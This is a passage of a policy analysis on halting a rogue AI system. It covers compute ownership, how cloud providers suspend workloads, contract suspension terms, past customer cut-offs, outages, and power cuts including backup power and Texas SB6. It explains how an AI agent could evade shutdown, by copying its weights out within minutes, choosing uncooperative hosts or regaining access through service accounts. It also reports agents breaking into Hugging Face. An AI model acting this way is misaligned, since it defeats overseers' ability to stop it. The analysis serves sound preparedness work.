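A company can send a command to all its data centers at once, but anyone cutting power or cables has to go building by building. Epoch's tracker, which relies on satellite images and building permits, covers 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. In early 2026 it still covered only a minority of the world's AI computing equipment. Google, the largest owner, has none of the five largest known sites, so its machines must be spread across many smaller ones.

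### Who has the rest

Specialist AI clouds probably own most of the capacity that Epoch can't assign to a particular company. There are at least dozens, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Like the larger cloud companies, they can cut off a tenant, but responders would have many more companies to contact. Some may have no one on duty at night who can make the decision.

This group overlaps with what NVIDIA calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote to build up their own AI capacity. These projects accounted for about 15% of the company's data center revenue in 2025. NVIDIA says most of its sovereign AI customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies seem to own most of the hardware, so a government that sponsored a project might still have to ask the hardware's owner to shut it down.

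Other companies buy chips for their own use, often to keep control of their data. Tesla, for example, reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips for training in September 2025. National laboratories and universities also have clusters. The owner of such a cluster is often also its operator and user, so a shutdown is simple if the owner agrees. If the owner refuses or hasn't noticed anything wrong, no outside cloud company can step in.

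Smuggled chips are even harder to find because their owners have reason to hide them. These estimates don't include personal computers, though an ordinary one has too little memory to hold the largest models.

### Capacity stopped and systems stopped

A few phone calls could usually halt a dangerous AI system if it needs a great deal of hardware, because three companies own half of the world's AI computing. At the end of 2025, only four companies owned as much computing power as OpenAI was using. A system on that scale could not move to new machines without at least one very large owner noticing.

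Training also needs a lot of hardware in one place, though less than these totals suggest. Epoch estimates that 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100e, so a server with eight of them equals about 20 H100e, and the 4,096 servers in NVIDIA's training example would equal about 82,000. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or roughly 100,000 H100e, which would be enough for that example. The most advanced training runs today may need far more. Still, a handful of companies can halt a training run in a known place much more easily than they can prevent anyone from starting another one elsewhere.

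One eight-accelerator server can hold a single copy of a trillion-parameter model. That server has the computing power of 20 H100 equivalents, a millionth of the world's stock of AI computing power. With older chips, holding the same model could take only sixteen H100s with 80 GB of memory each.

| Share of capacity stopped | H100e still running | Copies that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 million | 500,000 |
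| 75% | 5 million | 250,000 |
| 90% | 2 million | 100,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 100 |

The last column is an upper limit. Most of these machines are already busy with other work, and a rogue system would have to rent or break into them, though it would need to succeed only once to survive.

The number of copies matters as much as the share of capacity that responders can stop. If each copy runs on a randomly chosen part of the world's stock, independently of the others, and responders stop a share *s* of capacity, the chance that they stop all *n* copies is *s*ⁿ. Stopping 90% of capacity would stop a single copy 90% of the time, all of ten copies about 35% of the time, and all of fifty about 0.5% of the time.

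Real copies are not scattered at random. A closed commercial model runs mostly on the servers of a few large cloud companies, so the odds of stopping it are much better than the formula suggests. The odds are worse for a system that can choose where to run, because it could favor owners who are hard to reach or unlikely to cooperate. If responders know exactly where the only copy is, its host can stop it by switching off one server.

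## How a cloud provider suspends a customer's workloads

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's server without sending anyone into the building. Its staff do this through the control plane, the software that creates, changes and stops customers' machines. Customers use the same software to rent machines and hand them back. The machines run separately from the control plane, so a program already running on one can continue while the control plane is broken or after the customer has lost access to its account. A provider hosting a rogue AI system would therefore have to stop the customer's programs as well as lock the customer out.

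### Six steps and what they leave running

| Step | Effect on a program already running | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Keeps running | Renting more machines, opening stored files or changing settings |
| Block network traffic | Keeps running, cut off from the outside | Reaching victims, copying weights out, calling a model hosted elsewhere |
| Stop or delete the machines | Ends | Further work on those machines, until someone starts them again or rents replacements |
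| Disable storage and encryption keys | Usually keeps running on what is already in memory | Loading the weights again from that storage |
| Suspend the account | Ends, if the provider shuts down workloads as part of the suspension | Any further use of that account |
| Reclaim the hardware | Ends | Restarting on the same servers, which the provider wipes and rents to someone else |

The order matters because cloud customers often run software that automatically replaces failed machines. If the provider stops a machine but leaves the customer's credentials working, that software may rent another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, its account of a large outage in October 2025, describes similar automation inside Amazon, which tried to replace machines in its data warehouse service after their credentials expired. Revoking the customer's credentials first prevents the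 software from renting replacements. But an agent that is already copying its weights to another company's servers may not need to log in again, so in that case the network block should come first.

Stopping a machine erases its memory, which may hold the best record of what an agent was doing. A provider that has blocked the machine's network access can leave it running while investigators copy the memory.

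Revoking one person's access may do little to stop a customer's workloads. Under Google Cloud's suspension guidelines, a project (the container for a customer's machines and data) keeps running after Google disables one owner's account, as long as another owner is active, so Google recommends having several owners. An owner can also be a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Anyone with permission to act as that service account can use it to grant access to the project. An AI agent with that permission could regain access after staff removed the human owner whose password it had stolen.

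Suspending the whole project is more effective. Google shuts down the workloads, locks out the users and emails the owners to explain how they can appeal. Suspending a billing account stops everything attached to it. Google marks a suspended project for deletion only after nine months, so a mistaken suspension need not destroy the customer's work. After a billing suspension, customers may have to restart some services by hand. This would be useful after a loss-of-control incident, because lifting the suspension would not set everything running again.

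### Virtual machines, whole servers and leased clusters

A virtual machine is the easiest kind of rented computer to stop. It behaves like a separate computer but is a share of a physical server. The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that divides up the server, and can use it to stop the virtual machine whatever the software inside is doing.

A customer that rents a whole server may run its own software directly on the hardware, with no hypervisor. The provider can usually still turn the server off through a management controller (a small separate computer on the server's circuit board) or cut its network connection at the switch. An intruder with full control of the server might try to attack the controller, so the provider has to keep the controller out of customers' reach. If remote control fails, staff can cut the power to the rack.

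Stopping a single workload is harder on a cluster that one developer leases for years, because the developer typically runs its own scheduler, the program that decides which job goes on which server. The provider can tell that thousands of accelerators are busy, but it may not know which eight are running the model that has to stop. It can ask the developer. If the developer doesn't answer, or an agent has taken over the scheduler, the provider's quickest option is to stop the whole cluster. That would also stop all the developer's harmless work and cut off one of the provider's most important customers.

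### What the contracts allow

Standard contracts give providers broad freedom to act quickly. The AWS customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026, lets the company suspend any or all services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that a customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". AWS can also terminate the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which seems broad enough to cover a phone call from an official as well as a court order.

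Under an April 2026 version of the Google Cloud terms, Google asks a customer that breaks the acceptable use policy to correct the violation, and may suspend service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. However, Google may suspend immediately to protect its own services or other customers, to comply with the law, or if it suspects that an outsider has accessed the account. It may also suspend immediately if the customer breaches any of a list of restrictions, which include a ban on using the services in violation of the acceptable use policy, so Google does not have to wait 24 hours when a customer breaks that policy. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) detected a revision that further widened the grounds for suspension to cover customers that Google considers financial or behavioral risks.

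A day's warning would be far too long for an AI system that could copy itself. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take

1,560 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 1,250 seconds,

or about 21 minutes. At a tenth of that speed it would take three and a half hours. A provider that suspects an agent of trying to escape should give its notice after the network block, if the contract allows it.

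Some terms that protect customers in a billing dispute would be dangerous in an AI emergency. In a clause that Law Insider finds in 62 contracts, Oracle promises to give advance notice of a suspension "when reasonably practicable" and to keep the customer's data available during it. If the data included a model's weights, anyone with the customer's credentials might be able to retrieve them. The contracts include subscriptions to Oracle's NetSuite business software, so the terms for leasing an AI cluster may be quite different. AWS normally gives departing customers 30 days to retrieve their data, but it doesn't promise this when it terminates for cause.

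Both AWS and Google limit the damages a customer can recover, in most cases to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. AWS also disclaims liability for services being unavailable. A provider therefore risks little by wrongly suspending a small customer. A developer paying billions of dollars a year can negotiate different terms, and such contracts are rarely public. The published terms are therefore a good guide to what would happen to an agent renting a few servers under a new account, but not to what Oracle could do at Abilene.

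### Three customers cut off

Providers have used these powers against large and well-known customers. The cases below give some idea of how much warning customers receive and how long providers take to decide, though none involved rogue AI.

AWS suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, over posts that encouraged violence after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. AWS told Parler on January 9 that it would suspend all services at 11:59 pm the next day, and it did, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). AWS said it had already been raising concerns for weeks. Parler sued the morning after the suspension, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The judge refused on January 21 to order AWS to restore service, because another clause allowed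 AWS to suspend or terminate immediately if Parler was in breach. Parler had not denied that some posts broke the rules, so the ruling is a weaker guide to cases where the customer disputes the facts.

Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that ten days after the suspension, Parler had only a bare-bones web presence, which it ran through a Russian-owned service. A site with 15 million accounts is hard to move, but an AI agent might need only one suitable server, so Parler's difficulties are weak evidence that a suspension would stop an agent.

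Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company on July 18, 2025. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own data without warning, according to Nayara. A news agency report in Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) dates the suspension to Monday, July 28. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites sources who told Reuters it happened the previous Tuesday, July 22. The earlier date seems likelier because the Delhi High Court was already dealing with Nayara's petition on July 28.

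Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services on July 30, shortly before a court hearing. Nayara had complained that Microsoft was applying European law to an Indian company although neither US nor Indian law required it to. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Microsoft said it was still talking to the EU about keeping the service going. A provider that suspends a customer at one government's request may be taken to court in another country within days. This would matter in an AI emergency if the customer's home government did not accept that there was an emergency.

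Microsoft took much longer to disable services to a unit of the Israeli military. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and hired a law firm to conduct it. On September 25, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

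The cut was narrow. Crouse (2025) reported in *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* that Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, and GeekWire noted that the company would keep providing cybersecurity services to Israel. A provider can evidently single out one unit's storage within a government ministry's account, at least when it has weeks to prepare. But Microsoft had told the ministry about the cut late in the previous week, according to a Guardian report summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move its data to AWS.

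AWS acted much faster when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, but Anthropic had already made the decision. In the Israeli case, Microsoft had to establish what its customer was doing, which is probably closer to what a provider would face if an AI developer denied that anything was wrong.

### What the 2025 outages say about speed

Two accidents in 2025 tested the systems used to suspend workloads harder than any deliberate suspension has. On June 12, Google broke part of its control plane. Google checks every request from customers' software to see whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy change with some blank fields entered the database behind those checks. It spread worldwide within seconds, according to Google's incident report, which appears in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues*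 (2025). The checking software crashed in every region when it read the blank fields, and Google's services began to reject requests.

Engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had a switch for bypassing the faulty check, and they finished rolling it out within 40 minutes of the start. Most regions recovered within about two hours, but the large Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because all the restarting software overloaded the database.

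The failure stopped some AI services but not others. Google's own Gemini models were affected because requests to them pass through the checks. Rented machines that were already running were not affected, according to Google's initial report, so a customer running an open-weight model on one could have kept using it. However, Confluent (2025), a data company that uses Google Cloud, reported intermittent read and write failures on some running systems, as well as trouble creating new resources. In an emergency, a change to the control plane could similarly make a hosted model unreachable everywhere almost at once, but to stop a copy that a customer runs, the provider has to stop the machine.

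Amazon's failure on October 19 and 20 raises a different worry, that the provider might be unable to stop machines in the usual way. Two automated programs interfered with each other and left an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Other AWS software, including the software that manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines, could no longer find the database. The management software holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it renews by checking in every few minutes. The checks began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and leases gradually expired.

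According to AWS, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But once a server's lease had expired, its machines could not change state, which includes shutting down, until the server had a new lease. An order to stop a machine on one of those servers might therefore not have worked normally for several hours. AWS had re-established all the leases by 5:28 am, five hours and 40 minutes after the failure began, but launches of new machines did not fully recover until 1:50 pm. Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours. AWS could presumably still have cut the servers' power or network connections, but it would have had to do so without its usual tools.

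A rogue system in Northern Virginia that night could have kept running on the machines it had, but would have had trouble renting new ones there. Anyone who wants to stop a system from spreading could deliberately freeze launches of new machines across a region while looking for the machines to stop. Existing customers' programs would mostly keep running, though services that depend on adding or replacing machines would suffer, as several of Amazon's did.

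Commands to terminate machines can go wrong too. In May 2025, Google Cloud had problems worldwide terminating Spot machines, which it rents out cheaply because it can take them back at any time. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes and also affected the creation of machines in two regions (Google Cloud, 2025).

Google and Amazon responded to their big outages with changes that make sense for reliability but might slow an emergency stop. Google said it would spread policy data gradually, leaving time to catch errors, and let requests through when a check fails. Amazon is limiting how much capacity one of its traffic-balancing systems can remove at once when health checks fail. A provider that also wanted to be able to stop a model everywhere within seconds would need a separate route around these safeguards. Like a developer's own shutdown switch, that route would be a target for attackers.

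### Finding the right account

A provider can suspend an account in minutes if it knows which one. The first clue will often come from a victim that has logged the internet address of the machine attacking it. The cloud company that owns the address can look up which customer's account was using it at the time, but that customer may not be the one running the agent.

Suspension is more complicated when a customer buys through a reseller, a company that buys cloud services wholesale and sells them under its own terms. In Google Cloud's system, the reseller can suspend its own customers, so either it or Google could act. If Google imposes the suspension, the reseller may have to explain it, and customers have to work with the reseller to get it lifted. A standard AWS clause reproduced in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses* makes the reseller solely responsible for notifying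 the customer. AWS can cut off the accounts involved without asking the reseller, but if it needs to find out who is behind them, it may have to reach someone at the reseller in the middle of the night.

When an intruder uses a stolen account, tracing the account leads investigators to its owner, who is a victim. AWS's terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorized or not, so the provider is still entitled to suspend the account. Doing so could also take down the owner's website or hospital booking system. Blocking only the intruder's credentials and the machines it rented would do less damage, but would take longer and might miss something.

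Providers also limit how closely they look at customers' work. AWS promises not to access a customer's content except to run the service or comply with the law. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, and it uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services. Those tools might not detect a model that a customer installed on a rented machine.

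AWS's terms require only a valid email address and form of payment to open an account, and an AI agent might be able to obtain both. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, to make it harder for a rogue system to acquire computing power. Identity checks would also help a provider find a customer's other accounts and know whom to call.

Identity checks would not help with a stolen account, because its owner's identity has already been verified. A front company with genuine papers could also pass them, and so could a person whom an agent had paid or tricked into signing up. Checks on a customer also do not establish what its software will do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's cloud suppliers knew the company about as well as they can know any customer. Identity checks are best at slowing a system that is trying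 to rent machines on its own, which may make them worthwhile even if they do nothing about machines it already controls.

If an agent has accounts at several providers, suspending one account could alert it while the others still work. The providers would do better to act together, but they are competitors with duties of confidentiality. In the Parler case, an AWS executive swore that the company had an internal policy never to discuss one customer's affairs with another. AWS's customer agreement also bars it from disclosing a customer's content to third parties unless the law or a binding government order requires it. Providers and their lawyers could agree in advance on what information they may share in an emergency, such as internet addresses and payment details.

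## Cutting power to a data center

Cutting the electricity stops a computer regardless of what software it is running or who rents it. Responders don't need access to the customer's account or a working control plane, but they need to know which building the computer is in. They also have to cut every source of power to the building. Most data centers have at least three (the grid, batteries and generators) so that the machines keep running when the grid fails.

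### From the substation to the chip

A large data center usually takes power from the transmission grid at 100 kilovolts or more. A substation at or near the site lowers the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of heavy breakers and switches, then divides the power among the halls and can connect each hall to backup generators instead. The power next passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores enough energy to cover a short interruption, and goes on to the racks. Inside each server, power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that the chips use.

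The UPS design affects how to shut the site down. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes three designs in its review of a 2024 disturbance, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A centralized UPS uses one battery bank to support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. A decentralized UPS puts a small battery unit in each rack, supporting 3 to 4 kilowatts. In a rotary UPS, a spinning flywheel keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts.

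The utility can cut the grid supply by opening breakers on the lines that feed the site. It doesn't control the batteries and generators, which are on the customer's side of those breakers and can keep the building powered.

### What happens after the grid supply fails

Suppose a utility disconnects a 100-megawatt site that can run all its equipment for five minutes on batteries and two days on diesel.

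| Time since the cut | What powers the chips | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First milliseconds | Capacitors inside the servers | The grid voltage collapses, and the capacitors release their stored charge |
| Under a second | UPS batteries | The UPS takes over; some cooling equipment may stop |
| About 10 seconds to a minute | Batteries, then generators | Diesel engines start and reach full speed, the switchgear connects them, and cooling restarts |
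| About 5 minutes | Generators, or nothing | The batteries run out if the generators have failed to start |
| About 2 days | Generators, if fuel arrives | The tanks run dry without deliveries |

The response times of the capacitors and the UPS come from *Dark Gigawatts*, by Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk. The generator times are typical of diesel backup. If everything works, the chips never lose power.

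The batteries in this example have to store

100 megawatts × 5/60 hour ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours.

The generators have to supply far more. Over 48 hours the site uses 4,800 megawatt-hours, and a diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters for each kilowatt-hour:

4,800,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.27 liters ≈ 1.3 million liters.

At full load the site burns 27,000 liters of fuel an hour, nearly a full road tanker, so it needs about one delivery an hour once its tanks run low. The fuel supplier can stop sending trucks, or police can turn them back at the gate, and neither has to enter the building or touch any electrical equipment. But if the tanks are full, a blockade takes two days to have any effect, which leaves an AI agent plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere. Stopping the fuel is therefore mainly useful once somebody has cut the site's network connections.

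The owner, or an agent that controls the site, can also make the fuel last longer by switching off unneeded machines. The eight-accelerator server that can hold a trillion-parameter model draws about 14.3 kilowatts. A 2-megawatt UPS with five minutes of storage holds about 167 kilowatt-hours, enough to run that server for nearly 12 hours. Running it on diesel would take less than 4 liters an hour. These figures leave out cooling and the inefficiency of running large equipment at a tiny load. Even so, a fuel blockade would work much better against a system that needs the whole site than against a single surviving copy.

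### Shutting down from inside

The site's own staff are much better placed than the utility to cut power, because they can reach the equipment on both sides of the batteries.

Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, which protects people from fire and electric shock. It disconnects the machines from the UPS as well as from the grid, so they stop immediately. Operators tend to dislike these buttons because one careless press shuts down the whole room, and some sites leave them out.

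Staff can also open the breakers between the UPS and the racks. A 100-megawatt site with centralized UPS units would have 20 to 50 of them, not counting spares, so a small team could open their breakers fairly quickly. A site with batteries in the racks would have at least 25,000 battery units, and opening the breaker that feeds a rack would only switch the rack to its own battery.

A quicker way to stop such a site is to disable the generators' automatic start and then open the main breakers. The batteries run out about five minutes later, and everything goes off. If staff open the breakers first, the generators will start automatically. With a rotary UPS, staff also have to keep the diesel engines from starting.

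Another option is to stop the cooling. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so they soon overheat without pumps and fans. Accelerators slow down as they get hotter and eventually switch off to prevent damage. This is a poor first choice because nobody can predict which machines will stop first, and the heat may damage equipment belonging to customers uninvolved in the incident. It could still help if staff can reach the cooling plant but can't get into the halls.

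Manual controls have an advantage against a software agent. An agent that has taken over the building's control software might be able to reclose a motorized breaker or hide an alarm. Electricians routinely padlock breakers open before working on equipment, and the same padlock would keep the agent from restoring power.

A data center's staff can also cut power more precisely than a utility can. In the Brown University scenario, the utility could only disconnect the whole shared building, but the staff could switch off just the racks of the firm running the agent. They would have to be reachable, willing to act and convinced that the order was genuine.

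### Backup power in practice

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after losing their grid connection. In Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers, facilities have switched to backup power on a large scale at least four times since mid-2024.

The first was on July 10, 2024, at about 7 pm. A lightning arrestor, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept switching the line back on to test whether the fault had cleared, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds and cut the area's voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid, and NERC found that all of it was data centers. Data Center Dynamics reported that 60 data centers disconnected (*Virginia narrowly avoided power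 cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*).

The utility had not disconnected any of the data centers. Many have equipment that counts voltage dips and switches them to backup power if it detects three within a minute. They then stay on backup until staff reconnect them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand immediately left the grid and did not return for hours.

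A similar disturbance on February 17, 2025, also moved about 1,500 megawatts of load off the grid, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. PJM's largest event of this kind, on July 22, 2026, involved about 3,800 megawatts, according to Wharton (2026) in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, were that a conductor had pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. About 2,970 megawatts of load left the grid within about 25 seconds. This drop in load raised the voltage, and a second group of data centers, drawing about 1,100 megawatts, left the grid a minute later. This time the owners moved their sites back to the grid within 30 minutes.

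In these three cases the faults lasted only moments, and most of the sites could have stayed on the grid. The events are good evidence that dozens of data centers can switch to backup power at the same time, but little evidence of how long they could have run on it. NERC also relied on the owners' accounts of the cause, and a grid operator's meters can't show whether every machine behind them kept running.

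A 2025 substation fire in Loudoun County is closer to a deliberate power cut. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing Virginia's environment department, that the data centers the substation supplied ran on backup power for several days in late June and early July. If a utility had disconnected those sites to stop a rogue AI, it would have waited days for them to shut down.

### What a sudden cut does to the grid

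A grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so losing a large customer without warning pushes up frequency and voltage. When PJM's region lost just under 4% of its load in July 2026, the frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.092, and operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within their limits. Disconnecting one 100-megawatt site would cause far less trouble. A government disconnecting dozens of large sites would have to stagger the cuts or warn the grid operators first, and do the same when reconnecting them.

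NERC considers these sudden drops in load a growing danger. On May 4, it issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which requires action from the companies that receive it. The alert covers data centers with their own generation as well as ordinary ones. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the alert set out seven actions because NERC had seen load drop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

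The alert went to utilities and other companies already registered with NERC. Data centers aren't registered, but they may become subject to its standards later, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file the first such standards by December 31, 2026. Draft rules that Wharton describes would register the owner and operator of any computing site of at least 50 megawatts that connects at 100 kilovolts or more.

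The standards that NERC expects in 2027 would require data centers to stay connected to the grid through minor faults, because grid operators don't want them to disconnect. Registration isn't meant for stopping AI either, but it could help in an AI emergency because the public records of who owns and runs these sites are full of gaps.

### Sites with their own power plants, and one without backup

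Some AI data centers now get their main power supply from on-site generation, usually because a grid connection would take too long. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge tracks 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Much of that capacity isn't running yet, and some may never be built. In July 2026, for example, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied gas to fuel cells at Oracle's 2.5-gigawatt Project Jupiter.

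A utility can't cut power to a data center that is entirely off the grid, but the gas supplier can if it runs on gas. A large power plant can't keep much gas on site, so closing a valve on the pipeline would stop the turbines once the pressure fell. Other customers on the same pipeline might also lose their gas. The site may also have backup power. Axios describes a small off-grid data center in Virginia that kept running on diesel generators when its gas turbines went offline for 24 hours in July 2026.

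The power that AI chips draw can change sharply from moment to moment, which strains on-site generating equipment. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Fortune, 2026) cites a source who said the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks. The site added batteries to smooth the swings. These batteries might also give the site a few more minutes of power if someone cut off its gas, depending on how much energy they hold.

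Microsoft, by contrast, left out on-site generation and UPS systems for the accelerators at its Fairwater site near Atlanta because the local grid is so reliable, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). The company expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outage a year. The site is one of the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that it holds 636 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 769,000 H100s, which is more computing power than xAI owned in total at the end of 2025.

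At Fairwater, opening the right breakers outside the fence would stop the accelerators almost immediately, although other equipment there may have backup power. More sites, particularly training clusters, may also leave their accelerators without backup. A training run saves its progress regularly and can restart after an outage, so its owner may accept occasional interruptions to save money on generators. A service that answers customers around the clock has a stronger reason to pay for backup. Before relying on a power cut, responders would have to find out whether the site's accelerators have backup power.

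### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than most places in making large data centers prepare for disconnection. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, sets connection standards for new or expanded sites with at least 75 megawatts of demand, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. The standards apply in the area run by ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas.

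A separate clause covers customers that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Their utilities must have a procedure, including any necessary equipment, for cutting the customer's load. The equipment must be in place before the customer connects, a condition that the trade publication Utility Dive also reports.

The law limits this power to "firm load shed", when a grid operator is so short of electricity that it has to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. An AI emergency could happen when there is plenty of spare electricity. The utility would have a breaker and know how to open it, but the law would not require it to do so.

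Even a power cut that the law allows might not stop any computing. When the grid is short of power and ERCOT has used up most other options, it can have a utility tell some large customers to "either deploy" their on-site backup "or curtail load". This applies to customers whose backup can serve at least half of the site's demand. A data center that switches to diesel complies because it draws less power from the grid, but all its computers can keep running.

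Federal officials have used their emergency powers in the same way. In January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order allowed ERCOT to direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort during a winter storm. The department gave PJM the same authority two days later. It issued another order covering PJM's region for a heat wave from June 30 to July 3, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). The American Public Power Association reported the department's January estimate that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation was available nationwide. That capacity is a reserve for grid operators, but it would be an obstacle for responders trying to stop a rogue AI.

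The Texas commission tested its new powers on an AI data center that developers working in partnership with Google planned next to a wind farm in Armstrong County. The data center would draw up to 260 megawatts, and the wind farm can produce 265.5. On July 24, 2026, the commission ordered the data center to disconnect fully from ERCOT's system within 30 minutes of being told to in an emergency. ERCOT must give an hour's notice where practicable. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that an earlier order imposed a similar duty on a neighboring data center behind the same wind farm, bringing the total to 525.5 megawatts.

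The developers argued that 30 minutes was too fast and that abrupt shutdowns would damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that the developers had accepted this risk in exchange for a quicker connection. The developers' objection suggests that they expected at least some machines to stop. If a site doesn't have enough backup power, disconnecting it from the grid also halts its computers.

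The rules are meant to make data centers easier to disconnect, but they also give owners a reason to install more backup power, which may make the sites harder to shut down. Perkins Coie's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* describes projects adding generators and batteries to keep operating through curtailment. White & Case thinks the 30-minute rule could encourage long-lasting energy storage and sites that are completely separate from the grid. At the Armstrong County site, the developers were already building 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines, although the phase in this case was to connect only to the wind farm.

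### Why an order might fail, and what connection rules could change

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a US government order to cut power to a rogue AI could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power that keeps the data center running, and legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and legally.

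Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) summarizes the Brown argument that electricity rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer and don't account for the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency, so they focus on a moderately dangerous system. Legal doubts would probably shrink as the danger grew, but backup generators would still run just as well. Backup power therefore deserves more attention than the law in preparing for the worst cases.

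Grid connection rules could address both problems. A regulator has the most leverage before a new data center connects, because the owner needs permission and is usually in a hurry. Texas has shown that a regulator can demand disconnection equipment in advance, set a time limit and overrule complaints about damaged servers. Its July order also binds future owners of the site. A customer that had accepted emergency shutdowns as a condition of its connection would find it harder to challenge a shutdown in court.

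To stop computation, the condition would have to cover every source of power. The operator would have to disconnect from the grid, disable the generators, and cut the output of the batteries. Meters on the generators and UPS units could confirm the shutdown, and the operator could practice it one hall at a time. Senate Bill 6 already requires large customers to disclose their on-site backup to their utility. The operator could keep control of the switches and act on an order, so the utility would not need the ability to shut down a data center remotely.

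Regulators would still have to settle who could give the order. Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The Texas rules, by contrast, set out how to disconnect a site but allow it only for the sake of the grid. A workable system would need to define when an AI incident justifies disconnection and include a rule that covers backup power. A legislature would probably have to authorize both.

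The rules wouldn't cover off-grid data centers, which don't need a grid connection, and strict conditions might encourage more companies to build them. They also wouldn't cover older sites unless they applied retroactively. The 75-megawatt threshold is more than 5,000 times the load of a server that can hold one copy of a very large model, so the rules would work against big training runs and large fleets of agents but could miss a small copy in an office building.

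Remote switches would also attract attackers, as a developer's own shutdown switch would. Someone who could send false orders to many sites might cause a sudden loss of load like the one in Virginia in July 2026, or a larger one. Leaving the operator in control of the switches reduces that risk but lets the operator refuse an order to shut down.

A real shutdown rule might also be too slow on its own. Texas allows 30 minutes, but copying a very large model's weights can take only about 21 minutes, so the network links would have to be cut first.

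## Isolating a data center from the internet

Responders may need to isolate a data center before they try to halt its machines, so that a model's weights can't leave in the meantime. How hard this is depends on how many connections the building has and who controls them. A small site may have two or three, while a hyperscaler's site can use thousands, most of them in other cities.

### How a site reaches the internet

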